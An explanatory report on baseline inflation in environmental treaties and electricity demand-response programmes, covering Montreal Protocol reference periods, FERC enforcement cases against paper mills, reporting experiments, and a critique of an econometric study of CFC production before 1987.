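# Baseline inflation in agreements that set allowances or payments from reported data

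## What a baseline is and the ways it can be inflated

Some international agreements use figures that a country reports to set how much it may produce or how much money it receives. One is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2017 its parties lowered the Philippines' baseline for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used mainly as refrigerants and for blowing insulation foam, from 208.4 to 161.98 ODP-tonnes. An ODP-tonne is a tonne of a substance multiplied by its power to deplete ozone relative to CFC-11, an older gas of the same family. The baseline was the average of consumption in 2009 and 2010, and the Philippines had asked to replace its reports for both years. The 2009 figure went from 194.7 to 162.98 and the 2010 figure from 222.0 to 160.98, according to the decision's text on InforMEA, the United Nations'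 portal for environmental treaties.

The parties accepted that the Philippines had justified the new figures, but the correction does not show that anyone had raised the old ones on purpose. The country asked for the change itself and gave up more than a fifth of its baseline. It had also agreed to nearly the same lower level, 162.87 ODP-tonnes, under a decision of the committee that runs the treaty's fund for developing countries, according to the World Bank's *Project Information Document/Integrated Safeguards Data Sheet* (2018), a planning paper for a later phase-out project. The same paper lists the country's official imports for 2010, which come to 222.0 ODP-tonnes when the amount of each gas is multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential. The Philippines first reported that same figure, so its first report matched its own import database. Perhaps the database was wrong, or perhaps the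 report counted imports that the treaty leaves out. Neither the parties nor the World Bank explained why the first figure was wrong.

A baseline is the quantity from which the administrators of an agreement calculate an allowance, a required cut or a payment. The reference period is the year or years whose figures make up the baseline. An allowance is the amount that a party or firm may produce, consume or emit in a given period. For HCFCs in developing countries, the reference period was 2009 and 2010, and the allowance was the whole baseline from 2013, 90 per cent of it from 2015, 65 per cent from 2020 and 32.5 per cent from 2025. The Philippines' limit for 2020 would have been about 135 ODP-tonnes under its old baseline, compared with about 105 under the corrected one.

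Surplus allowances are allowances above what the holder would have used without any effort to cut. Some unused allowances result from real cuts and are therefore not surplus. The Philippines consumed 114.85 ODP-tonnes in 2016 against a limit of about 146, but a phase-out project was under way and may have produced part of that gap. A credit is a tradable unit that a project earns for a reduction, measured as the difference between actual emissions and an estimate of what they would have been without the project. Baseline inflation means raising a baseline, by false reporting or real extra activity, to gain a larger allowance or payment. A baseline that is too high for other reasons is not inflated in this sense.

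### From reports to limits and payments under the Montreal Protocol

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol obliges every party to send yearly statistics to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's office within the United Nations Environment Programme. For each controlled substance the party states how much it produced, how much it turned into other chemicals, how much it destroyed, and how much it imported and exported. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year. The Secretariat then works out two totals, and the basic formulas appear in the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026):

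Production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a controlled substance that a factory uses up in making another chemical. Consumption in this sense does not measure use, because a refrigerant that a wholesaler imports in December and sells the next summer counts in the year of import. The Secretariat multiplies each quantity by the ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of the substance and adds up the results for a group of chemicals. The 1,685 tonnes of HCFC-22 that the Philippines imported in 2016 came to about 93 ODP-tonnes. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older gases and which warm the climate, the Secretariat uses global-warming potential and gives the totals in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

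A country's consumption excludes certain uses, so it depends on how the country classifies a shipment as well as on the shipment's size. Sri Lanka first reported 34 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide, a fumigant, for 2024, when its limit was zero. It later confirmed that the gas had gone to quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the treaty exempts, and its recorded consumption fell to zero. In a reference period, a country can gain from the opposite classification, because a tonne recorded as refrigerant adds its full weight to the baseline and a tonne recorded as feedstock adds nothing.

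Baselines come from these yearly returns. Article 5 parties, the developing countries that have later deadlines, also have later reference periods. For CFCs, the first gases under control, developed countries use 1986 and Article 5 parties use the average of 1995 to 1997. For HFCs, most Article 5 parties use their average for 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline. An inflated HCFC baseline therefore also raises the HFC baseline, which is set more than a decade later for a different group of chemicals.

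Each party's limit for a given year is a percentage of its baseline, and the Secretariat checks the party's next report against it. The party supplies the data for both the baseline and the report. Bosnia and Herzegovina reported 1,081,601 tonnes of HFC consumption for 2024 against a limit of 1,066,653, an excess of 1.4 per cent. The Ozone Secretariat noted in 2025 that the country had asked to revise its baseline data, which would put it back within the limit. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), the revision had been made and the country was in compliance by July 2026. The committee, made up of ten parties, reviews suspected breaches and requests to change a baseline.

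Article 5 parties may also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's financial mechanism, which pays for equipment, training and technical help. The Ozone Secretariat puts the total for the Philippines at about US$41 million up to the end of 2025. When the World Bank planned the conversion of four Philippine air-conditioner factories, it explained that the Fund's Executive Committee sets each firm's maximum grant based on its baseline HCFC consumption, its baseline equipment and its local ownership. High consumption figures can therefore increase both the amount a country may import and the grants its firms receive for ending their HCFC use.

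### From emissions to tradable units under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also calculated allowances from past figures, but its parties could sell them. Developed countries and the former communist economies accepted caps on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each cap was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, 1990 for most countries (Aldrich and Koerner 2012, *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*). A country received assigned amount units equal to its cap, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had to cut by 8 per cent received 92 million units for each of the five years, 460 million in all. At the end of the period it had to hand in enough units to cover its actual emissions, and it could buy units if it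 fell short or sell any it had left. A generous base year in one country therefore let the countries that bought its units emit more as well.

Developing countries had no caps. They could host projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, which awarded credits for cutting emissions, and capped countries could hand in those credits in place of assigned amount units. The baseline for a project is an estimate of what emissions would have been without it, rather than a record of a past year. The number of credits depends on how far actual emissions fall below that baseline. Nobody can measure what would have happened without the project, so the estimate rests on data such as a plant's output, which the operator supplies. If the estimate is too high, the project earns credits for cuts that never happened. Each credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne, and because the host country has no cap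 to make up the difference, total emissions rise.

### How a baseline ends up too high

A baseline can be too high in three ways. The reported figure may exceed what actually happened. It may be accurate, but the holder may have increased its activity because an allowance or payment depended on it. Or it may accurately reflect activity that had no such motive, yet exceed anything the holder will need later. An auditor who compares reports with invoices and customs papers can detect only the first kind of excess.

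The most obvious way to inflate a baseline is to report false figures. For example, a ministry might know that its importers brought in 160 tonnes but report 220 to get a larger allowance. An audit could catch this, because trade leaves records in both countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19* lists the evidence that the parties accept for a change of baseline, including invoices, shipping and customs documents from the country or its trading partners, surveys, and information on national income and on trends in the business concerned. For 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of their exports by weight, which gives an auditor figures to compare with an importer's. Production for the home market is harder to check, because those sales cross no border.

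Honest errors can also inflate a baseline. In 2026 officials in Belize checked old invoices, packing lists and import licences and found they had used the wrong unit conversion factors for HFC imports. Their figure for 2021 fell from 1,137,903 to 112,035 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the recalculated baseline was 67 per cent lower. The Ozone Secretariat reported that its own check produced the same amounts, and the parties are due to consider the change in November 2026. An audit can establish that a figure is wrong, but it seldom establishes that somebody knew, and the parties do not require proof of knowledge. A country that wants a revision must explain why the old figure was incorrect and why the new one is right.

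Errors can also leave a baseline too low, and an honest correction then looks just like an attempt at inflation. Mali reported HFC consumption for 2024 at more than four times its limit and has asked the parties to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent, saying that its first figures had missed part of the market. It submitted signed declarations from importers and said that it could not obtain invoices and customs papers because of the country's security situation. The Implementation Committee judged the evidence insufficient and asked for more.

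Real extra production in the reference period is much harder to detect, because the invoices are genuine. In 2007 the parties chose 2009 and 2010 as the HCFC reference period for developing countries, so factories and importers knew well in advance which tonnes would count. That gave them an opportunity to inflate the baseline, but it does not prove that anyone did. An auditor would have to compare those years with years outside the reference period to look for a bulge, and even a bulge can mislead. In the World Bank's table the Philippines imported 3,603 tonnes of HCFCs in 2010 and only 2,559 in 2011, which looks like a rush to build up a baseline. But the country later withdrew its figure for 2010, and the correction removes the bulge. Its corrected consumption for 2010 is 160.98 ODP-tonnes, almost the same as the 161.2 ODP-tonnes calculated from the listed imports for 2011.

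A scheme that pays for destroying a waste gas can make it profitable to produce more of the waste. HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, and they could earn more by making more HCFC-22 or by letting the waste rate (tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22) rise. *REV0186* (2010), a note by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch on a request to revise the crediting rules, argued that output at some plants appeared to follow the chance to earn credits. It also suggested that some plants may have made more HCFC-22 than they would have without the scheme, despite a limit on the output that could earn credits. An auditor could detect this by comparing output with the crediting rules over several years, but would miss it by checking a single year's entries, because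 the meters and logbooks may be entirely correct.

Negotiators can also win a favourable reference year or formula without anyone falsifying data or overproducing. The Kyoto Protocol allowed countries in transition to a market economy to choose their own base year. The year 1990 suited Russia and parts of Eastern Europe because their heavy industry was still running hard, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. Aldrich and Koerner write that Russia's decision to ratify rested on the choice of 1990, and that Russian officials and foreign negotiators alike knew the country would end up with surplus allowances. Critics called these allowances "hot air", and estimates of the total for all such countries ran to billions of tonnes. This is not baseline inflation in the sense defined above, since the emissions could be real, the reports exact and the other parties aware of what they were accepting.

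## Working out what an inflated report is worth to the party that files it

A party that thinks of inflating its baseline can estimate beforehand whether it would pay. The calculation has the same form for a country that reports refrigerant imports and for a factory that draws power from the grid:

Gain = value of the extra allowances − cost of raising the figure − (chance of being caught × penalty)

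The first term is a sum over the years of the cap. For each year, the party multiplies the rise in its baseline by the share of the baseline it may use that year and by what one more tonne of allowance is worth to it. It discounts later years, because money in 2040 is worth less to it than money now. The cost of raising the figure is the net expense of real extra production or imports, or the expense of falsifying records, which is usually much smaller. The penalty includes fines and any allowances or payments the party has to give back.

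### One extra tonne under the Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Most developing countries had to freeze their HFC consumption at the baseline in 2024. They must cut it from that level by 10 per cent in 2029, 30 per cent in 2035, 50 per cent in 2040 and 80 per cent in 2045. A country that consumed, or claimed to consume, one extra tonne in each of the reference years 2020 to 2022 raised its baseline by one tonne. The table shows the total extra allowance from that tonne through 2044, both undiscounted and discounted to 2022.

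| Years | Share of baseline allowed | Extra allowance, tonnes | Discounted at 5% a year | Discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 5.0 | 4.12 | 3.45 |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 5.4 | 3.41 | 2.21 |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Total | | 16.4 | 10.16 | 6.88 |

Three extra tonnes therefore bring 16.4 tonnes of allowance, or about 5.5 for each. From 2045 the country keeps a fifth of a tonne every year indefinitely, but at a 5 per cent discount rate all those years together add only 1.4 tonnes to the discounted total.

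The prices here are invented for illustration. Suppose that each extra tonne costs an importer $1,000 after it has resold what it can of the gas, and that a tonne of allowance is worth $500. With interest at 5 per cent, the three tonnes cost about $3,150 in 2022 money and the allowances are worth about $5,080. Before any penalty, the importer gains about $1,930. It would break even if a tonne of allowance were worth about $310.

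This profit depends on the cap limiting what the country does. If the country would stay under its limit until 2035 anyway, the extra allowances of the first eleven years are worthless to it. Only 2.63 discounted tonnes remain, worth about $1,320, and the same scheme loses more than $1,800. This may be realistic for some uses of HFCs. In *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that makers of room air conditioners have moved from the blend R-410A to R-32, which warms the climate less, far ahead of the Kigali timetable because R-32 is cheaper to make and more efficient in hot weather. However, Andersen and colleagues are arguing for a faster phase-down, and a country whose stock of air conditioners is growing quickly could still reach its limit early.

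An allowance that the holder does not need can still have value if it can be sold. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country with an 8 per cent cut gained 4.6 units over five years for each extra tonne in its base year, and it could sell all of them. Their value to a seller depends on the price after everyone else's surplus has reached the market, which may be far below the price at the time of the negotiations.

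False records cost so little that inflating the baseline is profitable at almost any positive allowance value, and only the expected penalty, the last term of the formula, can deter it. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be at least five times the value of the extra allowances. An authority that only restores the true baseline recovers just the value of those allowances, so the party still gains on average by cheating.

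A party may also be unable to foresee part of the gain when it files. The parties agreed only in 2016 to count part of a developing country's HCFC baseline towards its HFC baseline, so no ministry reporting HCFC figures in 2010 could have relied on that benefit.

### A baseline fixed once and a baseline updated every year

The incentive under Kigali ended with the reference period, because from 2023 an extra tonne could no longer raise the baseline, and since 2024 it has used up allowance. Suppose instead that each year's allowance were the average of the previous three years' consumption. An extra tonne today would add a third of a tonne to the allowance in each of the next three years, which is worth 0.91 tonnes now at a 5 per cent discount rate. A holder at its limit would use one tonne of allowance to consume that tonne but get most of the value back, so each year its incentive to cut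 would be only about 9 per cent of the allowance price. Chinese producers competing for shares of a national HFC quota had a similar incentive to add tonnes during their reference years.

One advantage of updating the baseline is that a false or mistaken figure drops out after three years, whereas a fixed baseline keeps it until the agreement ends. In the example above, each tonne invented in a single year's report adds one tonne of later allowance. Under the Kigali Amendment, it adds about 5.5 tonnes.

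### Electricity customers who raised their own baselines

Electricity markets offer the best-documented cases of this calculation. Grid operators in the United States pay customers to use less power when demand is high, which they call demand response. They cannot observe what a customer would otherwise have used, so they pay for the difference between the customer's baseline and its metered use.

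The Rumford Paper Company ran a mill in Maine that needed about 95 megawatts and usually made nearly all of it with its own generator. In 2007 a consultant proposed that it join a programme in which ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid participants to reduce their purchases of grid power. ISO New England set a newcomer's baseline from its purchases between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days. According to the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets, Rumford turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts during those days. It bought the missing power from the grid for about $120,000, which it expected to recover within a week. It then went back to running the mill as usual, and this counted as a reduction. Over about six months, New England's electricity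 customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened, of which Rumford received $2.84 million.

The baseline was supposed to update with later meter readings, but ISO New England left out every day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut use, since use that day would not be normal. Rumford offered a cut every working day at the lowest permitted price, ISO New England almost always accepted, and the baseline hardly moved. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes the same method at a smaller mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue. Lincoln turned its generator down by 3 megawatts on the five days that set its initial baseline, spent about $10,000 on replacement power and received $379,016. Its offers failed on only seven days, and its baseline fell from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts in half a year. In February 2008 ISO New England raised the minimum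 offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, and Lincoln's last successful offer was for the week before the change took effect.

FERC's penalties show how much the last term of the formula depends on what a party can pay. FERC proposed to fine Rumford $13.25 million in its *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012). The settlement set a penalty of $10 million plus the return of the $2.84 million. At those amounts, the scheme would have been worthwhile only if the company put its chance of being caught below about 21 per cent. But Rumford was bankrupt by then, and FERC accepted $3.04 million in all, the $2.84 million plus $200,000. A firm that expected to lose only that much would profit on average if its chance of being caught was below about 89 per cent. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Its managers had repeatedly asked the consultants whether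 the plan was legitimate and were told it was, so they may have thought the risk close to nil.

Lincoln refused to pay the $5 million penalty that FERC imposed in 2013. FERC sued, but the company went into liquidation before the court decided the case. Also in 2013, FERC fined the advisers, Competitive Energy Services and its managing member, Richard Silkman, $7.5 million and $1.25 million respectively (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013).

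Even a solvent firm may face a fine that is small compared with its gain. In a later agreement with FERC, the industrial gas company Linde agreed to return $48.5 million it had received between 2017 and 2022 from a programme in the Midwest, and to pay a $10.5 million penalty. RTO Insider, a trade publication, described the load reductions as fabricated. A firm can fabricate a reduction without raising its baseline, but the same deterrence calculation applies to both. On those terms, and ignoring costs, such a scheme is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 82 per cent.

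Cases like these involve the firms that someone noticed. In *Money for Nothing?*, Chen and Kleit (2016) studied how common the practice was among 71 colleges, hospitals, businesses and other customers around Philadelphia from January 2010 to August 2011. PJM, their grid operator, calculated each customer's weekday baseline from the four highest of its last five working days without a cut. Average baselines rose by 15 per cent, while the area's peak demand rose by 1 to 2 per cent. Customers with more hours of experience in the programme also had higher baselines.

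The 15 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Many small customers left the programme during the first winter, which would have raised the average baseline even if no customer's own baseline had changed. When Chen and Kleit compared each customer only with itself over time, each extra hour of experience was associated with a baseline increase of 0.9 kilowatt-hours, down from 9.3 in the simpler comparison. At the average experience of about 900 hours, the smaller figure amounts to about 7 per cent of the average baseline. They also had no data on what customers used outside the hours of paid cuts, so they inferred manipulation from patterns in the data they had. For example, experienced customers offered cuts on cool, low-price days just after a hot spell had raised their baselines.

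Some of the methods they describe require no extra consumption. In their example, a shipbuilder uses 100 megawatt-hours an hour on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 from Wednesday to Friday, when it assembles ships. If it offers cuts only from Wednesday to Friday, its steel days set the baseline, and it collects payment for 40 megawatt-hours an hour that it was never going to use. The cost term in the formula is zero, and every meter reading is correct.

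A generous formula can waste more money than manipulation does. Frank Wolak's *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* analysed an experiment with 123 households in Anaheim, California, between June and October 2005. On days that the utility declared critical, one group received rebates for using less electricity than a reference level in the peak hours, and a control group did not. The rebate group used 12 per cent less than the control group in those hours. But the utility paid rebates on almost seven times the reduction that Wolak estimated, so roughly six-sevenths of the money bought no saving. He blamed the reference level, which he judged far too generous. Much of the measured saving also came from the rebate group using more on ordinary days, which is consistent with households raising their own reference levels. However, their use on the day before or after a critical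 day did not differ significantly from the control group's.

Carbon offset projects offer the same openings. *Money for Nothing?* distinguishes overconsumption to raise the baseline from what economists call adverse selection, where customers whose use is about to fall anyway are the likeliest to enrol. *Baseline manipulation in voluntary carbon offset programs* (2017) takes up both problems for buildings. Suppose that a project owner can add x tonnes to its reference emissions, that each further tonne costs more than the last (k times x), and that it will earn a credit price p on every added tonne for T years. Leaving out discounting, it keeps adding until the cost of the next tonne equals what that tonne will earn:

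k × x = p × T, so x = p × T ÷ k

Doubling either the crediting period or the credit price doubles the inflation. An owner that enrols a building it already planned to refit earns credits without inflating its reference emissions, so an auditor looking for inflated figures would find none.

### Rules that reward a low report

Customers overstated their baselines in these programmes partly because a high baseline cost them nothing once it was set. In *When it comes to Demand Response, is FERC its Own Worst Enemy?*, Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak propose treating consumers in the wholesale market the same way as producers. A customer would then have to buy power before selling it back, so claiming a high baseline would mean paying for that much power.

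Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019), in *Tell the Truth or Not?*, tested how far such a charge changes what people report. In their experiment, 623 students in Malaysia played firms that told a regulator how much they would emit without controls. The regulator could not check the reports but issued permits based on them. Some groups got the permits free, some paid the full price, and some paid but received part of the money back under a formula by the economist Juan-Pablo Montero. Each session ran for 20 paid rounds, with one, two or three firms in each industry.

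In the experiment, one firm has true emissions of 22, and the regulator issues it permits equal to half the emissions it reports.

- With free permits, the firm wants 22 of them so that it need not cut at all, and it reports 44.
- If it has to pay for them, a higher report brings more permits but also a higher price on each one. The firm's total cost is lowest at about 7.3 permits, so it reports about 14.7.
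- Montero's formula refunds half the payment in this set-up, which leaves the firm paying exactly the damage that its emissions cause. Its cost is then lowest at 11 permits, and it reports the true 22.

The students moved towards these answers. They overstated when permits were free, understated when they had to pay for them, and reported almost truthfully under the refund. With free permits, the predicted overstatement grew from twice the true figure for one firm to four times for three firms, and the students' overstatement also grew with the number of firms. In industries of two or three firms, charging the full price brought reports close to the truth, so a regulator may not need the refund there. However, the experiment had no inspections or fines, so it shows how people report when they face no penalty for lying.

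Reporting higher consumption raised a country's baseline under the Montreal Protocol, but another rule gave some developing countries a reason to under-report. As Andersen and colleagues quote the treaty, a developing country qualified for a ten-year delay in its first deadlines if its yearly consumption of the original CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone-depleting potential (ODP), was below 0.3 kilograms per head, either when the treaty took effect for it or at any time until 1 January 1999. For a country of 10 million people, the limit was 3,000 ODP-tonnes. If its true consumption was 3,200, reporting 2,900 would have lowered its baseline by 300 tonnes but gained it ten more years and access to the Multilateral Fund. A country far below the limit could only gain from a high figure. The reference period for CFCs in developing countries, 1995 to 1997, fell inside the qualifying window, so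 the same yearly return could affect both a country's baseline and its eligibility. An auditor therefore needs to know which side of a threshold a country is on before deciding whether to look for over-reporting or under-reporting.

### Which of these findings carry over to states

The same arithmetic applies to HFC limits. Five days of metering set Rumford's payments for six months, and three years of reported data set a country's limits for decades, so in both cases a small outlay in a short, known period brings benefits for much longer. But a country waits longer for the benefit. Rumford expected its money back within a week, while an importer who bought extra gas in 2020 got no allowance for it until 2024. Governments and firms that discount future gains heavily, or do not expect to last until the allowance arrives, would value it much less.

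A mill sets its own baseline and keeps the payment. In a country, a ministry files the return but importers or producers usually benefit from the larger allowance, so the ministry may have little motive of its own to inflate the figures unless the industry presses it. The Philadelphia customers could also learn from hundreds of hours of paid cuts, whereas a state sets a baseline for a group of chemicals only once. Still, by 2020 most developing countries had already set baselines for CFCs and HCFCs.

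Some reporters are more honest than the formula predicts. Raymond and Cason (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Affirmative and Negative Motivations for Compliance*, gave 328 students at Purdue University tradable permits and had them report their own emissions. A computer inspected each report with a probability of either 25 or 50 per cent, and the fine was 400 experimental dollars for each unreported unit. At a permit price of about 210, hiding a unit paid on average even under the stricter inspections, where the expected fine was 200. Many students reported truthfully anyway. Those who thought their allocation unfair hid more, and honesty fell when the instructions described the game as emissions trading rather than as an abstract exercise with coupons. The students were tempted to understate emissions under an existing cap, so the study does not measure how often people would overstate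 a baseline, or how officials act on behalf of a government. If the result on fairness holds for officials, countries that resent the terms of a treaty would be more likely to misreport.

Enforcement is the part of FERC's experience that applies least to the Montreal Protocol. FERC had hourly meter data, could compel a firm to answer, and could fine it up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The parties to the Protocol work from annual totals and from documents that the reporting government largely supplies. They also want every country to stay in the treaty, which limits how hard they can punish one, much as bankruptcy limited what FERC could collect from Rumford.

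## Choosing the reference period

The calculations in the last section assumed that a party knew which years would count. That depends on whether the negotiators choose a past year, a future year, or an average of several years. Nobody can add output to a past year, although a government can still misreport what was produced or imported. If the agreement names a future year, everyone who reads it learns when an extra tonne of production or imports will be worth most. Averaging several years, past or future, makes each year count for less.

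### How much notice the Montreal Protocol gave

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used all of these. The table draws on the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) and *Avoided CO2e*, a set of notes by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that lists every baseline rule. The last column gives the time from the meeting that adopted the rule to the first day of the reference period.

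| Gases | Countries | Reference period | Agreed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Developed | 1986 | September 1987 | None; the year had ended 8 months earlier |
| CFCs and halons | Developing | 1995–1997 | September 1987 | 7 years |
| Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Developed | 1989 | June 1990 | None; ended 6 months earlier |
| Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Developing | 1998–2000 | June 1990 | 7½ years |
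| HCFCs | Developed | 1989 | November 1992 | None; ended almost 3 years earlier |
| HCFCs, first rule | Developing | 2015 | December 1995 | 19 years |
| HCFCs, present rule | Developing | 2009–2010 | September 2007 | 15 months |
| Methyl bromide | Developed | 1991 | November 1992 | None; ended 11 months earlier |
| Methyl bromide | Developing | 1995–1998 | December 1995 | None; the first year was almost over |
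| HFCs | Developed | 2011–2013 | October 2016 | None; ended almost 3 years earlier |
| HFCs | Most developing | 2020–2022 | October 2016 | 3 years |
| HFCs | Other developing | 2024–2026 | October 2016 | 7 years |

The parties agreed on every reference period for developed countries after it had ended, and on every period for developing countries before it had ended, in most cases before it had begun. The last period in the table closes at the end of 2026, so the countries in that group can still raise their baselines. The difference goes back to an argument about fairness. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that in the talks of April 1987, Argentina's delegate said industrialised countries caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution and had emissions per head several times higher, so the treaty should not control developing countries to the same extent. A later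 reference period leaves a poor country room to grow, but it also lets importers and factories know in advance which years to inflate.

The parties' first rule for HCFCs gave developing countries a very long warning. Consumption in 2015 would have set the limit from 2016 until a complete phase-out in 2040, so one extra tonne in 2015 would have brought a tonne of allowance in each of 24 years. In 2007 the parties replaced this with a baseline equal to average consumption in 2009 and 2010, and a limit that falls in steps. One extra tonne in each of those years brings a total of 11.6 tonnes of allowance up to 2039, or 5.8 per extra tonne. The change cut the return on an extra tonne by about three-quarters, even though it left firms 15 months to prepare. In practice they had longer, because such proposals must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on them.

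A later reference year also raises a growing country's baseline even without manipulation. In *Changes in HCFC Consumption and Emissions from the U.S. Proposed Adjustments* (2007), prepared for the US Environmental Protection Agency, the consultancy ICF International estimated that moving developing countries' base year from 2015 to 2010 would cut their permitted consumption between 2010 and 2040 by 480,000 ODP-tonnes, or 22 per cent of the expected world total. ICF International assumed that consumption would grow by 9 per cent a year until the freeze, which would make consumption in 2015 54 per cent higher than in 2010. At 5 per cent a year, the lowest rate it considered reasonable, the difference would be 28 per cent. It also assumed that countries would use their full allowances, but noted that countries had often stayed below their caps.

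HFC consumption was growing faster still. The advocacy group IGSD (2016) put the increase at 10 to 15 per cent a year in much of the world. At that pace, a country would consume 2.4 to 3.5 times as much in 2021 as in 2012, the midpoints of the two main HFC reference periods. An auditor who finds a steep rise in a reference period therefore has to subtract ordinary growth before calling any of the rise inflation.

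### Could CFC producers have seen 1986 coming?

The year 1986 was over when delegates signed the treaty, but a treaty had been planned since March 1985, when 43 countries met in Vienna and agreed to negotiate a binding agreement in 1987. From then on a producer could guess that its output in the next few years might matter, without knowing which year. In February 1987 the chairman of the talks was still asking delegates what base production figure the limits should use, and Sweden and the European Community spoke only of a freeze at "current" levels, according to UNEP's report on that session. By the end of April, UNEP head Mostafa Tolba, the United States and the Community had all proposed 1986. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that base year on 1 May.

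A factory had at most 21 months, from March 1985 to December 1986, to raise its baseline, and it did not know that 1986 would be the reference year. Economists had already shown in theory that producers might increase output before an agreement to win a better baseline. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) were the first to look for this in production data, in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*.

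Firms reported CFC production in confidence to an industry body, which published only a total for producers in eight industrial countries and their subsidiaries. Separate figures existed only for the United States. Auffhammer and colleagues subtracted the US figures from the total and treated the remainder, mostly the European Community and Japan, as one player called the rest of the world. The data cover CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main gases, for each year from 1958 to 1987.

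In their model, each player picks the output that suits it best, given what it expects the other to produce. For the United States this gives:

US output = constant + slope × output of the rest of the world + effect of the oil price + effect of US GDP

The equation for the rest of the world has the same form. The oil price stands in for production costs and GDP for demand. The slope measures how many tonnes a player adds when the other adds one, which the three economists call its aggressiveness. They let the slope change in 1975, after Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their finding that CFCs destroy ozone, and again in 1983, when they consider negotiations towards binding limits to have begun. Because each player's output affects the other's, they estimated the two equations together.

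| Years | Extra US tonnes for one more tonne elsewhere | Extra tonnes elsewhere for one more US tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

US producers became less aggressive, while producers elsewhere became more so. Auffhammer and colleagues used the change between the first and last periods to estimate a net increase of about 200,000 tonnes over the four years before the treaty, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made. They believe the true figure may be higher, because their "rest of the world" group includes subsidiaries in Canada, Norway and Sweden, which had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols. The raw figures also turn at about the right time, with world production falling by 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982 and then growing by 6.2 per cent a year until 1987.

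### How far the estimate can be trusted

The main problem with the anticipation explanation is timing. Seven-eighths of the change in the rest of the world's slope had happened by 1975–1982, when, according to Auffhammer and colleagues, there were no plans for an international agreement. The slope then rose only from 1.69 to 1.78. They call this a 13 per cent increase in aggressiveness, but it is 5 per cent. Their reported t-values imply standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.25 on the two shifts, so a difference of 0.09 between them could easily be noise. They found a break in 1983, significant at the 1 per cent level, which shows that the old equation stopped fitting but not why. If only the changes after 1982 are attributed to anticipation, the 200,000 tonnes falls to roughly 25,000 or 30,000.

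The slope for 1983–1987 is estimated from five annual figures, and one of them is for 1987, when extra output could no longer raise a 1986 baseline. The whole study uses 30 observations to estimate twelve coefficients in two equations. The Durbin–Watson statistics, which show whether one year's errors carry over into the next, were 1.30 and 1.52, where 2 would mean no carry-over. Those values are inconclusive in a sample this small. The three economists concede that the values may indicate a misspecified model, but report that the estimates barely changed when they tried other specifications.

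The slopes may not measure responses. In the usual model of firms that choose quantities, a firm cuts back when its rival expands, because the rival's output pushes the price down. Here both players expand together in every period. Multiplying the two slopes for 1983–1987 gives 1.03, so one extra US tonne would lead to 1.78 more tonnes elsewhere, which would lead to 1.03 more US tonnes, and output would keep growing without limit. Output did not grow like this, which suggests that the slopes reflect something that affected both players at once, such as the spread of refrigerators and air conditioning. Auffhammer and colleagues explain the first period's slopes this way.

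Recovery from the early 1980s recession would also make output turn upwards around 1983. The GDP terms should account for this, but the US term has the wrong sign and is not statistically different from zero, and the term for the rest of the world is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Foreign producers may also have taken customers from American ones. The United States banned non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that producers elsewhere became more aggressive as they moved into part of the US firms' market. A firm that expands to win customers raises its baseline as a side effect. This would explain, without reference to a treaty, why the largest shift came in the years around the ban.

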